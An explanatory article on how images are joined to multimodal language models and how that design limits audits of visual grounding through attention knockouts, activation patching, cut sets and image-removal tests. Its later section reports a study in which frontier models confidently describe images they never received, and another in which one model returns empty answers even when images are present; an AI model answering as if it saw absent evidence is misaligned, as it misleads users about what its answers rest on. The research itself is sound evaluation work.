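# How the way images are joined to a language model determines where its use of visual evidence can be checked

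## How do images get into a language model, and what would an audit of grounding check?

A multimodal language model accepts images along with text and usually answers in text. People use such models to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures. If someone uploads a photograph of a ripe banana and asks what colour it is, the model may correctly answer "yellow". A language model with no image input would very likely give the same answer, because text about bananas usually describes them as yellow. The answer alone therefore doesn't show whether the model used the photograph.

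A second photograph helps. If the same question about an unripe banana brings the answer "green", the picture made a difference. If the answer is still "yellow", the model's prior knowledge prevailed, and its earlier success deserves less credit. (Even then, some information about the green banana may have reached the later stages of the network and simply lost out.)

An output is grounded when it depends on the evidence supplied, here an image, rather than on what the wording or the model's prior knowledge suggests. A grounded answer can still be wrong, as when a model says a ripe banana is green because greenish light fell on it. Computer vision also uses "grounding" more narrowly, to mean finding the region of a picture that a phrase refers to. *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on vision-language models (Vo, 2026), lists grounding next to referring expressions as a standard task of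 this kind. A model could be good at locating bananas in pictures and still answer a question about their colour from memory.

An audit is a test by which someone other than the model establishes whether, and through which part of the network, an output depended on the image. Asking the model whether it used the photograph does not qualify, since the reply is one more output of unknown origin. An auditor might want to know any of the following:

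- Did the output depend on the image at all? Swapping the photograph or withholding it tests this.
- On which part of the image did it depend? Here the auditor recolours the banana and leaves the table alone, then does the reverse.
- Through which part of the network did the dependence run? This takes access to the model's internal vectors, and so to its weights or to a cooperative developer.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The colour in the reply might depend on the photograph because of a green tablecloth rather than the banana. An auditor who knows that the reply depends on the banana still does not know where in the network to put a monitor, or what to disconnect to be sure that the picture can no longer influence the text. The way images are joined to the language model matters most for that last problem.

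### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 32 layers and uses vectors with 4,096 entries. At each position in the sequence, the model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. After the last layer, the vector at the last position determines the probability of each possible next token, such as "yellow" or "green".

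Attention moves information between positions. In self-attention, each position produces three vectors, called the query, key and value. The weight *A*ᵢⱼ depends on how well the query at position *i* matches the key at position *j*, and position *i* receives the weighted sum of the values. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. In text-generating models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The other main component of a layer, the feed-forward network, works on each position separately, so in a standard transformer any information the word "banana" picks up from elsewhere in the sequence comes through attention.

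Cross-attention takes its queries from one sequence, here the text, and its keys and values from another, here the image. Raschka notes in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs* that if both sequences are the same, this is just self-attention.

An image has to be converted into vectors before either kind of attention can use it. An image encoder, usually a transformer itself, cuts the image into patches and produces a vector for each. According to Raschka, the encoder of Meta's Llama 3.2 divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid, which makes 196 patches. The patches exchange information by self-attention inside the encoder, so the vector for a piece of banana may also contain information about the table. Anyone asking which part of the image mattered has to account for this. A connector, also called an adapter or projector, then converts the encoder's output into vectors of the size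 the language model takes. An image token is a vector that stands for a patch or code of the image.

### Three designs

In a cross-attention model, the image features stay outside the text sequence, and text positions attend to them in dedicated layers. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) made this design well known. It froze a pretrained image encoder and a pretrained language model, then inserted new cross-attention layers between the language model's existing layers. In these new layers, the queries come from the text, and the keys and values come from the image. Each new layer multiplies its output by tanh(α) before adding it to the residual stream, where α is a number that the layer learns and that starts at zero. Since tanh(0) is 0, the new layers contribute nothing at the start of training, and the combined model behaves exactly like the original language model. The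 image gains influence as the values of α move away from zero.

Llama 3.2 uses the same design, with cross-attention in every fourth block. Raschka reports that these layers add about 3 billion parameters to the 8-billion-parameter language model and 20 billion to the 70-billion-parameter one. Meta kept the language model's parameters fixed while training the image side, so that the combined model could replace the text-only model on text tasks.

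A projection model maps the features of an image encoder into the token sequence of a pretrained language model. LLaVA is the standard example. As Dong and Crisan (2025) describe in *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, the encoder turns image patches into vectors, an adapter maps them into the language model's input space, and the model receives them joined to the question's tokens as one sequence. The language model processes this sequence with its ordinary self-attention and needs no new layers, which is a large part of the design's appeal. Developers commonly train only the adapter at first and unfreeze the language model later, so its weights also adapt to image tokens.

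Connectors differ in how much they compress. A linear layer passes on one vector per patch. The Q-Former, the connector of the 2023 model BLIP-2, has a fixed set of 32 learned queries that draw on the encoder's features by cross-attention, and only the resulting 32 vectors go on to the language model. Flamingo has a very similar compressor, the Perceiver Resampler, which reduces any image to 64 vectors. A model's family depends on where these vectors go, not on how the connector produces them. BLIP-2 is a projection model because its vectors enter the language model's input sequence, whereas Flamingo's feed the separate cross-attention layers. Compression makes auditing harder, since none of BLIP-2's 32 vectors has to correspond to any one place in the picture.

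Developers train an early-fusion model from the start on image and text tokens in one sequence, without a pretrained language model. Meta's Chameleon is a recurring example in research on information flow. An image tokenizer converts the picture into discrete codes from a fixed list, much as a text tokenizer converts a sentence into entries from a vocabulary. One transformer then learns to predict the next token, whether text or image. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compares Chameleon and a similar model, Emu3, with four models that started from pretrained language models. In all six, a special end-of-image token directly follows the image tokens and signals the change to text. It represents no patch of the image, but it can attend to every patch before it.

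Chameleon and LLaVA both place image tokens ahead of the question and use self-attention to combine the two. The image tokens are discrete codes in Chameleon and projected encoder features in LLaVA. The models also differ in training, since LLaVA starts from a language model already trained on text, while Chameleon is trained on text and images from the start.

Some models mix the designs. NVIDIA's NVLM-H puts a thumbnail of the image into the token sequence and supplies the high-resolution detail by cross-attention. Qwen3-VL inserts projected image tokens as LLaVA does. It also feeds image features into the language model at several depths, as *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026) describes, so blocking the image input at the first layer would still let image features in at the others.

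### The names are not settled

Researchers use "early", "late" and "native" in ways that contradict one another. Dong and Crisan and *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) both sort models by where they combine image and text vectors, but some of their labels differ. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) sorts them by when images enter training. LLaVA is "early fusion" under one scheme and "late fusion" under another.

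| Source | LLaVA and its kind | Flamingo and its kind | Trained from scratch on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and Crisan | early fusion | deep fusion | no label |
| *Leveraging Visual Signals* | early fusion | late fusion | native fusion |
| *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* | late fusion | late fusion | early fusion |
| Serra and colleagues | non-native | no label | native |

The term "native" causes the most confusion. Serra and colleagues reserve it for models that developers train from scratch on images and text, with no pretrained language model and no text-aligned encoder, and that can generate images as well as text. The word usually implies all of this, but many authors use it for models that meet only some of these conditions. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes "native" pre-training that scores the model only on its text predictions, so it doesn't teach the model to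 produce images. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) presents a "native multimodal" model that Moonshot AI built by further training an existing language model, Kimi K2, on images and text together.

Much of the confusion goes away if we separate when multimodal training begins from how images enter the model. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) defines early fusion as multimodal training from the first step, whether or not the model has an image encoder. *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?* (2026) likewise treats early-fusion pretraining and the removal of the separate encoder as two research directions, which a developer can pursue separately or together.

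### Which designs are in use in 2026

The Qwen models show why the distinction matters. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, advertises "early fusion training on multimodal tokens". Yet the model still has an image encoder, and *Ovis-Embedding* describes how the encoder's compact visual tokens are inserted into the stream of language tokens. *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* adds that this happens once, through a single merging module, whereas Qwen3-VL injects visual information repeatedly. So Qwen3.5 was trained like an early-fusion model but takes in images like a projection model. Qwen lists the type of its successor, Qwen3.6, as "Causal Language Model with Vision Encoder", which describes the architecture but not the training. Results from an experiment on Chameleon, which has neither such an encoder nor a merging module, may not apply to either Qwen model.

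Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 may be a similar case. In its July announcement, Kimi (2026) promised "native vision capabilities" and left further details of the architecture to a technical report. *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?* counts K3 among models with early-fusion pretraining and lists encoder-free designs separately, so "early fusion" again seems to describe the training schedule.

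Google's Gemma 4 models process images in two ways. According to the model card on Hugging Face, the 12-billion-parameter version has no image encoder. Instead, lightweight linear layers project raw image patches straight into the language model's input space. The other Gemma 4 models have dedicated encoders. Removing the encoder simplifies the path from pixels to tokens, but it doesn't show when images were introduced in training.

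*HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), a developer's report on a plain projection model, is unusually explicit about how images are joined to the language model. The team used the vision architecture of Qwen2.5-VL, connected it to the language model through one linear adapter, and left the language model's attention mechanism unchanged. They also kept training the encoder throughout to improve its handling of Korean material. None of these 2026 documents describes a model with separate cross-attention layers. Llama 3.2, an open-weight model of that type, dates from September 2024.

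The public documents cited here for two leading closed models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, don't explain how images are joined to the language model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the number of training images as more than a billion and describes a text-output model with multimodal understanding. It also states that GPT-6 Astra is not a fine-tune of a prior model, which may hint at early fusion but doesn't rule out text-only training first within the same project. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data filtering and reinforcement learning but not architecture. Anthropic's system card for *Claude Fable 5* mentions a proprietary mix of training data, and DeepLearning.AI's report on the release, *Behold Mythos!*, lists the architecture as undisclosed. An outsider can still swap the banana photograph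 and compare these models' answers, but can't trace the image's route through the model without the developer's help.

### Blocking a route and replacing a vector

Where the weights are open, two methods do most of the work. Attention knockout means blocking chosen positions from attending to others, in chosen layers, and measuring how the output changes. Serra and colleagues do this by setting the relevant weights *A*ᵢⱼ to zero in every head of the selected layers. With the banana:

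An auditor can show the model a green banana, ask its color, and block the question's tokens from attending to the image tokens in layers 10 to 20. If the answer changes from "green" to "yellow", it depended on something those connections carried.

Activation patching means replacing an internal vector with the one from a run on a different input, to see whether the output follows:

An auditor runs the model on an image of a green banana and saves the residual-stream vector at one position in one layer. The auditor then runs the model on an image of a yellow banana, replacing the vector at the same position and layer with the saved one. If the model now answers "green", the saved vector was enough to change the colour in the answer.

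Serra and colleagues use a finer measure than whether the word changed. They compare the next-token probabilities from the patched run with those from the run that supplied the vector. For every possible token they take the smaller of its two probabilities, then add these up. The score ranges from 0, when the distributions have nothing in common, to 1, when they are identical. With invented numbers, suppose the green photograph gives "green" 0.8 and "yellow" 0.2, while the yellow photograph gives "green" 0.1 and "yellow" 0.9. The overlap is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If patching a vector from the green run into the yellow run gives "green" 0.7 and "yellow" 0.3, the overlap with the green run rises to 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, so changing that one vector has removed most of the difference between the two predictions.

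If knocking out a component destroys the answer, that component is necessary for producing it. A patch shows that a component is sufficient to redirect the output when changing it alone, with the rest of the run left as it was, changes the answer.

It is easy to confuse whether a position is necessary with whether it carries visual information, and this usually leads to errors when the information is redundant. If two positions each hold a complete record of the banana's colour and the model can use either, blocking either one alone leaves the answer intact. A researcher who tests them singly may conclude that neither matters, because only blocking both reveals the dependence. The opposite error can occur when the model needs a position for something else, such as parsing the prompt. A knockout then ruins the answer even though the position carried no colour information. Running the same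 knockout on questions that need no image is a sensible check for this.

A patch can also pass a sufficiency test trivially. Patching the vector at the last position after the last layer will always reproduce the other run's next token, because that vector determines the token. This happens in every model, so it doesn't show what route the information took. A patch is informative when it is made in an early layer and replaces only a small part of the activations.

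How much a knockout reveals also depends on the photograph. If an auditor cut every connection from image to text for the ripe banana, the model would probably still answer "yellow". That would show that the image was not necessary for this answer, but not that it played no part in the intact run. Knockouts are most informative on items like the green banana, where the picture and the model's prior knowledge disagree.

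Some newer models also need more than the standard attention knockout. *Ovis-Embedding* describes the language model of Qwen3.5 as a repeating pattern of three linear-attention layers followed by one full-attention layer. A linear-attention layer of this type folds earlier tokens into a running summary and does not compute a separate weight for each pair of positions, so it has no *A*ᵢⱼ to set to zero. A knockout written for LLaVA would act on only a quarter of the layers in Qwen3.5, and image information could still pass through the rest.

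## Through which connections can image information reach the answer?

A model's design limits the routes that image information can take, whatever the model learned in training. An auditor can work out these limits before running any experiment. Information moves between positions only through attention, so the possible routes for a banana's colour from the image tokens to the word "green" depend on which positions can attend to which others, and in which layers.

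A cut set is a set of connections whose removal leaves no route from the image to the answer. The answer can't depend on the image once the whole set is removed, but it still might if any route remains.

### What a text position reads

Take one text position *t*, in one attention head of one layer. It has a query *q*ₜ, and every position *i* that it may attend to has a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ. In a projection model, image tokens and text tokens go into the same sum:

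outputₜ = Σᵢ *A*ₜᵢ *v*ᵢ, where *A*ₜᵢ = exp(*q*ₜ·*k*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*q*ₜ·*k*ⱼ)

Both *i* and *j* run over the image tokens and the text up to *t*. The formula leaves out a constant that scales the scores. The division makes the weights add up to 1, so more total weight on the image means less on the text. Early-fusion models use the same equation.

A cross-attention model has two separate sums:

outputₜ = Σᵢ *A*ₜᵢ *v*ᵢ (text only) + *g* · Σⱼ *C*ₜⱼ *u*ⱼ (image only)

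Here the weights *A* sum to 1 over the text alone, and the weights *C* sum to 1 over the image alone. The image values *u*ⱼ come from the cross-attention layer's own parameters. The factor *g* is a gate, or 1 in a model without one. Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025), in *CASA*, describe the two designs in much this way and put both terms in the same block. Flamingo and Llama 3.2 give cross-attention its own layer, but that layer also adds its output to the residual stream.

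The two equations are closer than they look. Kuo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Homogeneity of Vision and Text Tokens in Large Vision-and-Language Models*, show that the single sum of a projection model splits exactly into two:

outputₜ = *w*ₜ · (attention to the image alone) + (1 − *w*ₜ) · (attention to the text alone)

This result comes from grouping the image terms and the text terms, then multiplying and dividing each group by its own total. The weight *w*ₜ is the image's share of the sum of exponentials. For example, if the three image tokens have exponentials of 1, 2 and 1, which add up to 4, and those of the text add up to 12, then *w*ₜ is 4/16, or 0.25. So a projection model also performs cross-attention in every layer, using the language model's own parameters and a mixing weight that varies by head, text position and image.

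Blocking the image in a cross-attention layer therefore leaves the text term of the equation unchanged, but in a projection model it can change the text term too. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout for text-only models in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They set the blocked scores to minus infinity before the division, as do Zhang, Yadav and colleagues in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*. The remaining weights then add up to 1, so the text term in the example grows from 0.75 of its full size to all of it. Setting the image weights to zero after the division would leave the text term at 0.75. Both methods block the image content, but they pass different vectors to the later layers, so part of any change in the answer may come from the rescaling.

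### The gate

In Flamingo, *g* is tanh(α), the learned factor that starts at zero. Each new layer has its own value between −1 and 1, which is the same for every text position and picture. A projection model has no such factor. Its *w*ₜ depends on the input and is never exactly zero, because exponentials are always positive, so an auditor has to mask the scores to make it zero.

Closing the cross-attention gates in a trained Flamingo removes the image but doesn't quite restore the original language model. Alayrac and colleagues follow each cross-attention step with a new feed-forward layer that has its own gate, and while that gate is open, the layer still alters the text vectors. Closing all the gates restores the original model exactly, since its parameters stayed frozen. The two settings provide useful baselines, one without the image and one without any of the new layers.

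For Llama 3, the matching text-only model is the instruction-tuned version. The developers swapped it in for the later stage of training and kept it frozen, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

How much a gate adds depends on both its own size and the size of the vector it multiplies, so the gate's size alone doesn't measure how much the image matters. A gate of 0.5 on a small vector can add less than a gate of 0.1 on a large one. In the smallest Flamingo model, the gates moved quickly away from zero during training and tended to be larger in deeper layers. Alayrac and colleagues warn against reading much into this increase, because the vectors may also change in size with depth.

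### Cutting the image off

In a cross-attention model, image information can enter the text only through the outputs of the cross-attention layers. If an auditor sets all of these outputs to zero, the answer is independent of the image, but any layer left active can still pass image information to the text. Llama 3 has one cross-attention layer for every four self-attention layers. At that spacing, a 32-layer language model has eight cross-attention layers, and all eight receive image tokens. Meta's video version adds more cross-attention layers for the frames, so an audit of video answers also needs to cover those.

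In a projection model, image information cannot reach the answer if the auditor blocks every position after the image, including the end-of-image token, from attending to any image token in any layer. Before layer 1, the vectors at these positions come from the vocabulary and contain nothing about the image. In each layer, attention can then combine only vectors that are free of image information, and the feed-forward component works on each position separately. The vectors therefore remain free of image information through the last layer, and so does the answer. The argument fails if any of these positions can attend to an image token in any layer.

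For example, a toy model with 4 layers receives 3 image tokens, 1 end-of-image token and 2 text tokens, and produces a one-word answer at the last text token. Each of the three positions after the image can read the three image tokens in all four layers, so the full cut is 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 connections per head. In a model with a single cross-attention layer, the same three positions read the image tokens only once, so the full cut is 9 connections.

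If the auditor of the projection model blocks only the 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 direct connections from image tokens to text tokens, image information can still reach the text tokens through the end-of-image token. That token can receive the information in layer 1 and pass it to the text tokens in layer 2.

We can also count the routes this leaves open. We define a route by the positions it visits and the layers in which it moves between them, ignoring any exchange among the image tokens. Each image token has 4 direct routes to the answer, 6 through the end-of-image token, 6 through the first text token, and 4 through both. That makes 20 routes per image token, or 60 for all three. Blocking the 24 direct connections removes two-thirds of the connections but only half of the routes.

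| Model and intervention | Connections blocked per head | Routes left |
|---|---|---|
| Projection or early fusion: all later positions, all 4 layers | 36 | 0 of 60 |
| Projection or early fusion: the 2 text tokens only, all 4 layers | 24 | 30 of 60 |
| Projection or early fusion: all later positions, layers 2 and 3 only | 18 | 33 of 60 |
| Cross-attention: all later positions, its one cross-attention layer | 9 | none |

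For a one-word answer, cutting 30 of the 36 connections is enough. The other six carry image information to the end-of-image token and the first text token in the last layer, too late to affect the answer. Blocking the last position from all five earlier ones means cutting only 20 connections, but it removes the question along with the image. The 36 are the right comparison because they leave all connections among text tokens in place. In a longer answer, every generated word is another later position, which adds 12 connections in the projection model and 3 in the cross-attention model.

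Real models have far more connections. In the prompts that Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, measured for Qwen3-VL-8B, an image takes up about 2,305 tokens, and the language model has 36 layers. With 30 later positions, the full cut comes to about 2.5 million connections per head. The number itself is no obstacle, since one mask covers them all. Mistakes are more likely to come from overlooking a position or an entry point, and some recent designs make that easy:

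- Qwen3-VL's additional image features come from three depths of its encoder and enter at the first three language-model layers, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). They go to the image positions, so the full attention mask cuts them off, which deleting the image at the input would not.
- Gemma 3 lets the tokens of an image attend to one another in both directions. This doesn't change the cut, because the information stays among the image tokens.
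- π0.5, a robot-control model, lets images and instructions attend to each other in both directions, as Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, describe. Here the auditor must also block any text that comes before the image.
- Models with linear attention, such as Qwen3.5, need an equivalent block on their running summaries.

A quick way to catch such mistakes is to swap the photograph for another of the same size while the cut is in place. The answer's probabilities should stay the same, apart from rounding errors. If they change, image information is still reaching the answer by some route. The sizes need to match because the number of image tokens can shift the position numbers of the text that follows, and because some models receive the size as part of their input. Emu3, for instance, has tokens that describe the image's dimensions, as Serra and colleagues note.

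### Why partial knockouts can miss a route

Most published knockouts leave some routes from the image to the answer open, so they are not cuts. Researchers use them to locate the layers where information moves, which requires leaving most of the network intact. Zhang and colleagues, for example, block a window of 9 layers at a time in a 40-layer version of LLaVA, so at least 31 layers always stay open. In the toy model, if the auditor blocks every later position in layers 2 and 3, image information can still enter the text in layer 1 or layer 4, and more than half of the routes survive. A large drop in accuracy would show that the window matters for the answer, but the auditor could conclude very little if accuracy didn't drop.

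The width of the window is a compromise, because no width both gives a precise location and guarantees that no information gets past the block. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) tests widths from 1 to 11 layers on recognising speakers in video. Windows of 1 or 3 layers produced only small, noisy effects because the block was "easily bypassed by remaining attention edges". A window of 11 layers blurred the location the experiment was meant to find. The paper uses 7 layers.

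Choosing too few positions causes similar errors. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, gave Qwen2.5-VL the picture it needed for a question along with five irrelevant ones. They collected 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly with the right picture alone and incorrectly once the others were present. They then blocked the irrelevant pictures in various ways and counted how many of these errors disappeared:

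- Blocking them from the position that produces the answer, in layers 9 to 17, repaired 3%.
- Blocking them from all text positions in the same layers repaired 47%, and spoiled only 5% of the answers that had been right all along.
- Blocking them from all text positions in all 28 layers repaired 57%.

Much of the irrelevant pictures' influence on the answer went through other text positions, so the 3% alone understates it. Even the all-layer block left a route open, because the relevant picture's tokens could still attend to any irrelevant picture placed before it and pass the information on. Blocking the window of 9 layers achieved most of the effect of blocking all 28, so blocking a window can reveal an important route, though it can't rule out others.

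Shi and colleagues found something similar in OpenVLA, a robot-control model with the projection design that reads images and an instruction before generating actions. When they blocked the actions from attending to the image in every layer, the success rate fell from 75.5% to 44.0% on one set of simulated tasks and from 58% to 1% on another. Where the robot still succeeded, it probably used image information that had already reached the instruction's tokens. When they blocked the exchange between image and instruction during reading, the success rate fell to zero on all four sets of tasks.

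### After the image has entered the text

An auditor can use the small cut set of a cross-attention model to find where image information comes in, but it helps much less in tracing where the information goes next. Once a cross-attention layer has written something about the banana into a text position, ordinary self-attention can carry it to any later position, as in the other designs.

When a prompt contains several pictures, Flamingo relies on the language model's self-attention to carry information from the earlier ones. Each text position attends directly only to the most recent picture before it, but Alayrac and colleagues note that earlier pictures can still affect the output through self-attention. Böhle and colleagues use this effect deliberately in their video models. Cross-attention reaches only the latest frame, but after each frame they place a few "gist tokens", which attend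 to that frame and stay in the text sequence. When a question is about an earlier frame, the model has to rely on these tokens. In practice, they use the marker that already follows each image in many chat formats. So a cross-attention model can also have a position that summarizes the picture, much as the end-of-image token might in the toy example.

Suppose a model with cross-attention writes, "The banana is green, so it isn't ripe yet." The word "ripe" might depend on the photograph in at least three ways. The model may have attended to the image again at that point, used image information stored earlier in the vectors of the question, or continued from the word "green", which was already in the text. If the auditor turns off cross-attention only at the position that produces "ripe", information can still arrive by the other two routes. Even turning off cross-attention completely leaves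 the colour available in the text if "green" has already been written.

Separating these contributions is hard in any transformer. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) distinguishes the direct path between two tokens from the indirect paths through the tokens between them. A later token can give more or less weight to an intermediate token, but it cannot single out the part that came from a particular source. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) estimates each input's contribution by treating the connections as pipes whose capacities are the attention weights and calculating the maximum flow from that input. This includes indirect paths, but a high-capacity connection may carry nothing about the banana's colour. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026), a study of how text models retain information outside their attention window, makes the general point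 that the architecture only provides a path. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained model uses it.

### The order of the prompt

In most of the examples so far, the question follows the image. Text-generating models usually let a position attend only to earlier ones, so if the question comes first, the image tokens can attend to the question's tokens, but not the reverse.

If the two text tokens in the toy model come before the image and the model answers from the end-of-image token, only one position follows the image, and the full cut shrinks from 36 connections to 12. Real prompts usually also have a few formatting tokens after the image, but when the question comes first, image information can't reach the answer through it.

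Abhinandan and colleagues measured both effects in Qwen3-VL-8B. They compared the image tokens' vectors with those from a prompt containing only the image, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. When the question came after the image, the average similarity was 0.91, and they attribute the small difference to the system prompt at the start. When the question came first, the average fell to 0.86, and similarity for the most affected patches fell to 0.62. An image token in a question-first prompt therefore also depends on the question, so an auditor who patches it into a run with a different question may transfer information about the old question too.

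The same researchers then blocked the answer position from attending to the image in all 36 layers, using 250 pairs of yes/no questions. Accuracy stayed at 0.588 when the question came last, but fell from 0.576 to 0.480 when it came first. Only in the question-last prompt could image information still reach the answer through the question's tokens. Blocking the same number of random text tokens made almost no difference under either order, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the drop.

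Putting the question before the image leaves fewer routes to check, but models tend to do worse that way. On NaturalBench, a test that gives credit for a group of related questions only if all the answers are right, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.270 with the question first and 0.351 with the question last. LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to everything when the question came first, so its answers didn't depend on the picture. Of the five models, only Gemma 3 showed no clear difference. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports higher accuracy for image-first prompts across several model families. The content is the same in both orders, so the gap must come from differences in the model's computation. An audit should therefore use the same prompt format as the model's users.

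In a standard cross-attention model, the image tokens never attend to the text, so the question can't change them whether it comes before or after the image. Order still matters in Flamingo, where text attends only to images that precede it, so the tokens of a question placed before the image get no information from it.

### One wiring diagram for two designs

Models with the same layout can use image features in very different ways. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, studied models that receive image features both at the input and at several deeper layers. They recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue, supplied the altered version only at the input or only at the deeper layers, and asked what colour the object was. In the original DeepStack model, altering the features at the deeper layers changed 63% of the answers, while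 altering those at the input changed 5%. In Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, altering the input features changed 65% to 74% of the answers, and altering those at the deeper layers changed none. All three models have the same kinds of entry, but they were trained separately, and their deeper layers receive different material: enlarged sections of the picture in DeepStack, and intermediate encoder features in Qwen3-VL.

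The same reasoning applies to projection models such as LLaVA and early-fusion models such as Chameleon, which the toy model's 36 connections describe equally well. Yet Serra and colleagues found that the end-of-image token is a bottleneck for image information in Chameleon and Emu3 but not in LLaVA. The connections can't explain this difference, because all three models have routes through the end-of-image token and around it. The difference must come from training or from the image tokens themselves.

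## What can be learned by changing or removing the image, without looking inside the model?

Knockouts and patches require access to a model's internal vectors. Someone who can only send prompts can still withhold the image, swap it for another, or edit one detail so that the right answer changes, and then compare the model's answers. The procedure is the same for Llama 3.2, LLaVA and Chameleon.

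### Withholding the image

If a model does almost as well on a visual test without the images, its ordinary score says little about whether it uses them. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, express the loss as a fraction, which they call image reliance:

image reliance = (score with image − score without image) / score with image

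A value of 0 means withholding the images does not lower the score, and 1 means the model gets nothing right without them. The table gives scores for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, a projection model with 4 billion parameters. On CountBench, for example, its reliance is (83.7 − 10.4) / 83.7 = 0.88.

| Test | Score with image | No-image score | Image reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 98.5 | 74.0 | 0.25 |
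| MMMU (college-level exams) | 52.0 | 43.2 | 0.17 |
| VQAv2 (everyday photographs) | 81.1 | 40.1 | 0.51 |
| CountBench (counting objects) | 83.7 | 10.4 | 0.88 |
| NaturalBench (paired photographs) | 27.6 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

The zero on NaturalBench comes from the test's design. The test pairs each question with two photographs that call for different answers, and a model that receives neither photograph will normally give the same answer both times, so it can't get a whole group right. A reliance of 1.00 therefore doesn't measure how well the model sees, and the model still fails on 72.4% of the groups even when it receives the photographs.

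Guessing distorts the formula in the other direction. Suppose a model scores 50% on four-option questions with the image and 25% without it. Its reliance is 0.5, but random guessing would also score 25%, so the model may not have inferred any answers from the wording. Subtracting 25 percentage points from both scores first would raise the reliance to 1.

Formatting errors can distort results more. Cambrian-8B, another projection model, scored 8.5 on the spatial test CV-Bench with images and 33.7 without them, giving a reliance of about −3. Palacios and colleagues attribute this to wrongly formatted answers and leave the result out of their averages.

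### Closed models without their images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran this test on GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-3-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Pro. They call an answer a "mirage" if it describes an image the model never received, without any sign of doubt. Their mirage score is the score without images divided by the score with them, which equals 1 minus image reliance. Without images, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 questions (47.9%) in MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. It scored 76.0% with images, so its mirage score is 63%.

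Across six benchmarks, three of them medical, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average when the images were removed. Individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top. Asadi and colleagues also state that, on every benchmark, every model's accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added. Their counts from a later step don't quite fit this. Without images, Gemini-3-Pro correctly answered 335 of 1,042 questions (32.1%) on MicroVQA, a microscopy test. With images it scored 68.8%, so the images added 36.7 points. The two steps may have used different runs.

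The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy when the image is missing. In the main experiment, the prompts told the model to answer from the image and didn't mention that it was missing. The researchers then gave GPT-5.1 the same questions but added that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it fell in 23 subjects, rose in 5 and stayed the same in 2.

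Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has two modes, a cautious one when it is told to guess and another in which it behaves as if it had an image and picks up on subtler cues in the question. That may be right, but the added instruction also asked for a written reason, and they tested only one model. Either way, telling a model to guess can understate how much of a benchmark it can answer from text, so a tester should try both wordings and report the higher no-image score.

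Another of their experiments shows how well a model can do with text alone. They trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the frontier models they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. None of its answers can be grounded in an X-ray, because it has no way to take in images.

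One response is to discard the questions that models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues remove every question that at least one of three models answers correctly this way, which eliminates 75.3% of MMMU-Pro. But if three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75³ = 58% of questions, so many of the discarded questions may have needed the image. The filter also keeps questions whose text leads the model to a wrong answer. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images in place, less than the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

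Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, applied the same rule with five models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It flagged 61.0% of multiple-choice questions, while random guessing by five models would have flagged 69.9%. GPT-5.5 lowered the count by returning an empty response to 78.9% of all questions when the image was missing, though it also did so for 38.4% when the image was present. With a closed model, it can be hard to tell whether an empty response comes from a refusal, a length limit or a technical fault.

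### Swapping the image

A missing image is an unusual input, and a model may react to the gap itself. Swapping in another image keeps the format of the prompt intact. Ahmed and colleagues give a definition of grounding that amounts to an ideal swap test:

*G* = average of KL( *p*(answer | question, image) ‖ *p*(answer | question, other image) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. So *G* is zero exactly when the choice of image never affects the answer probabilities.

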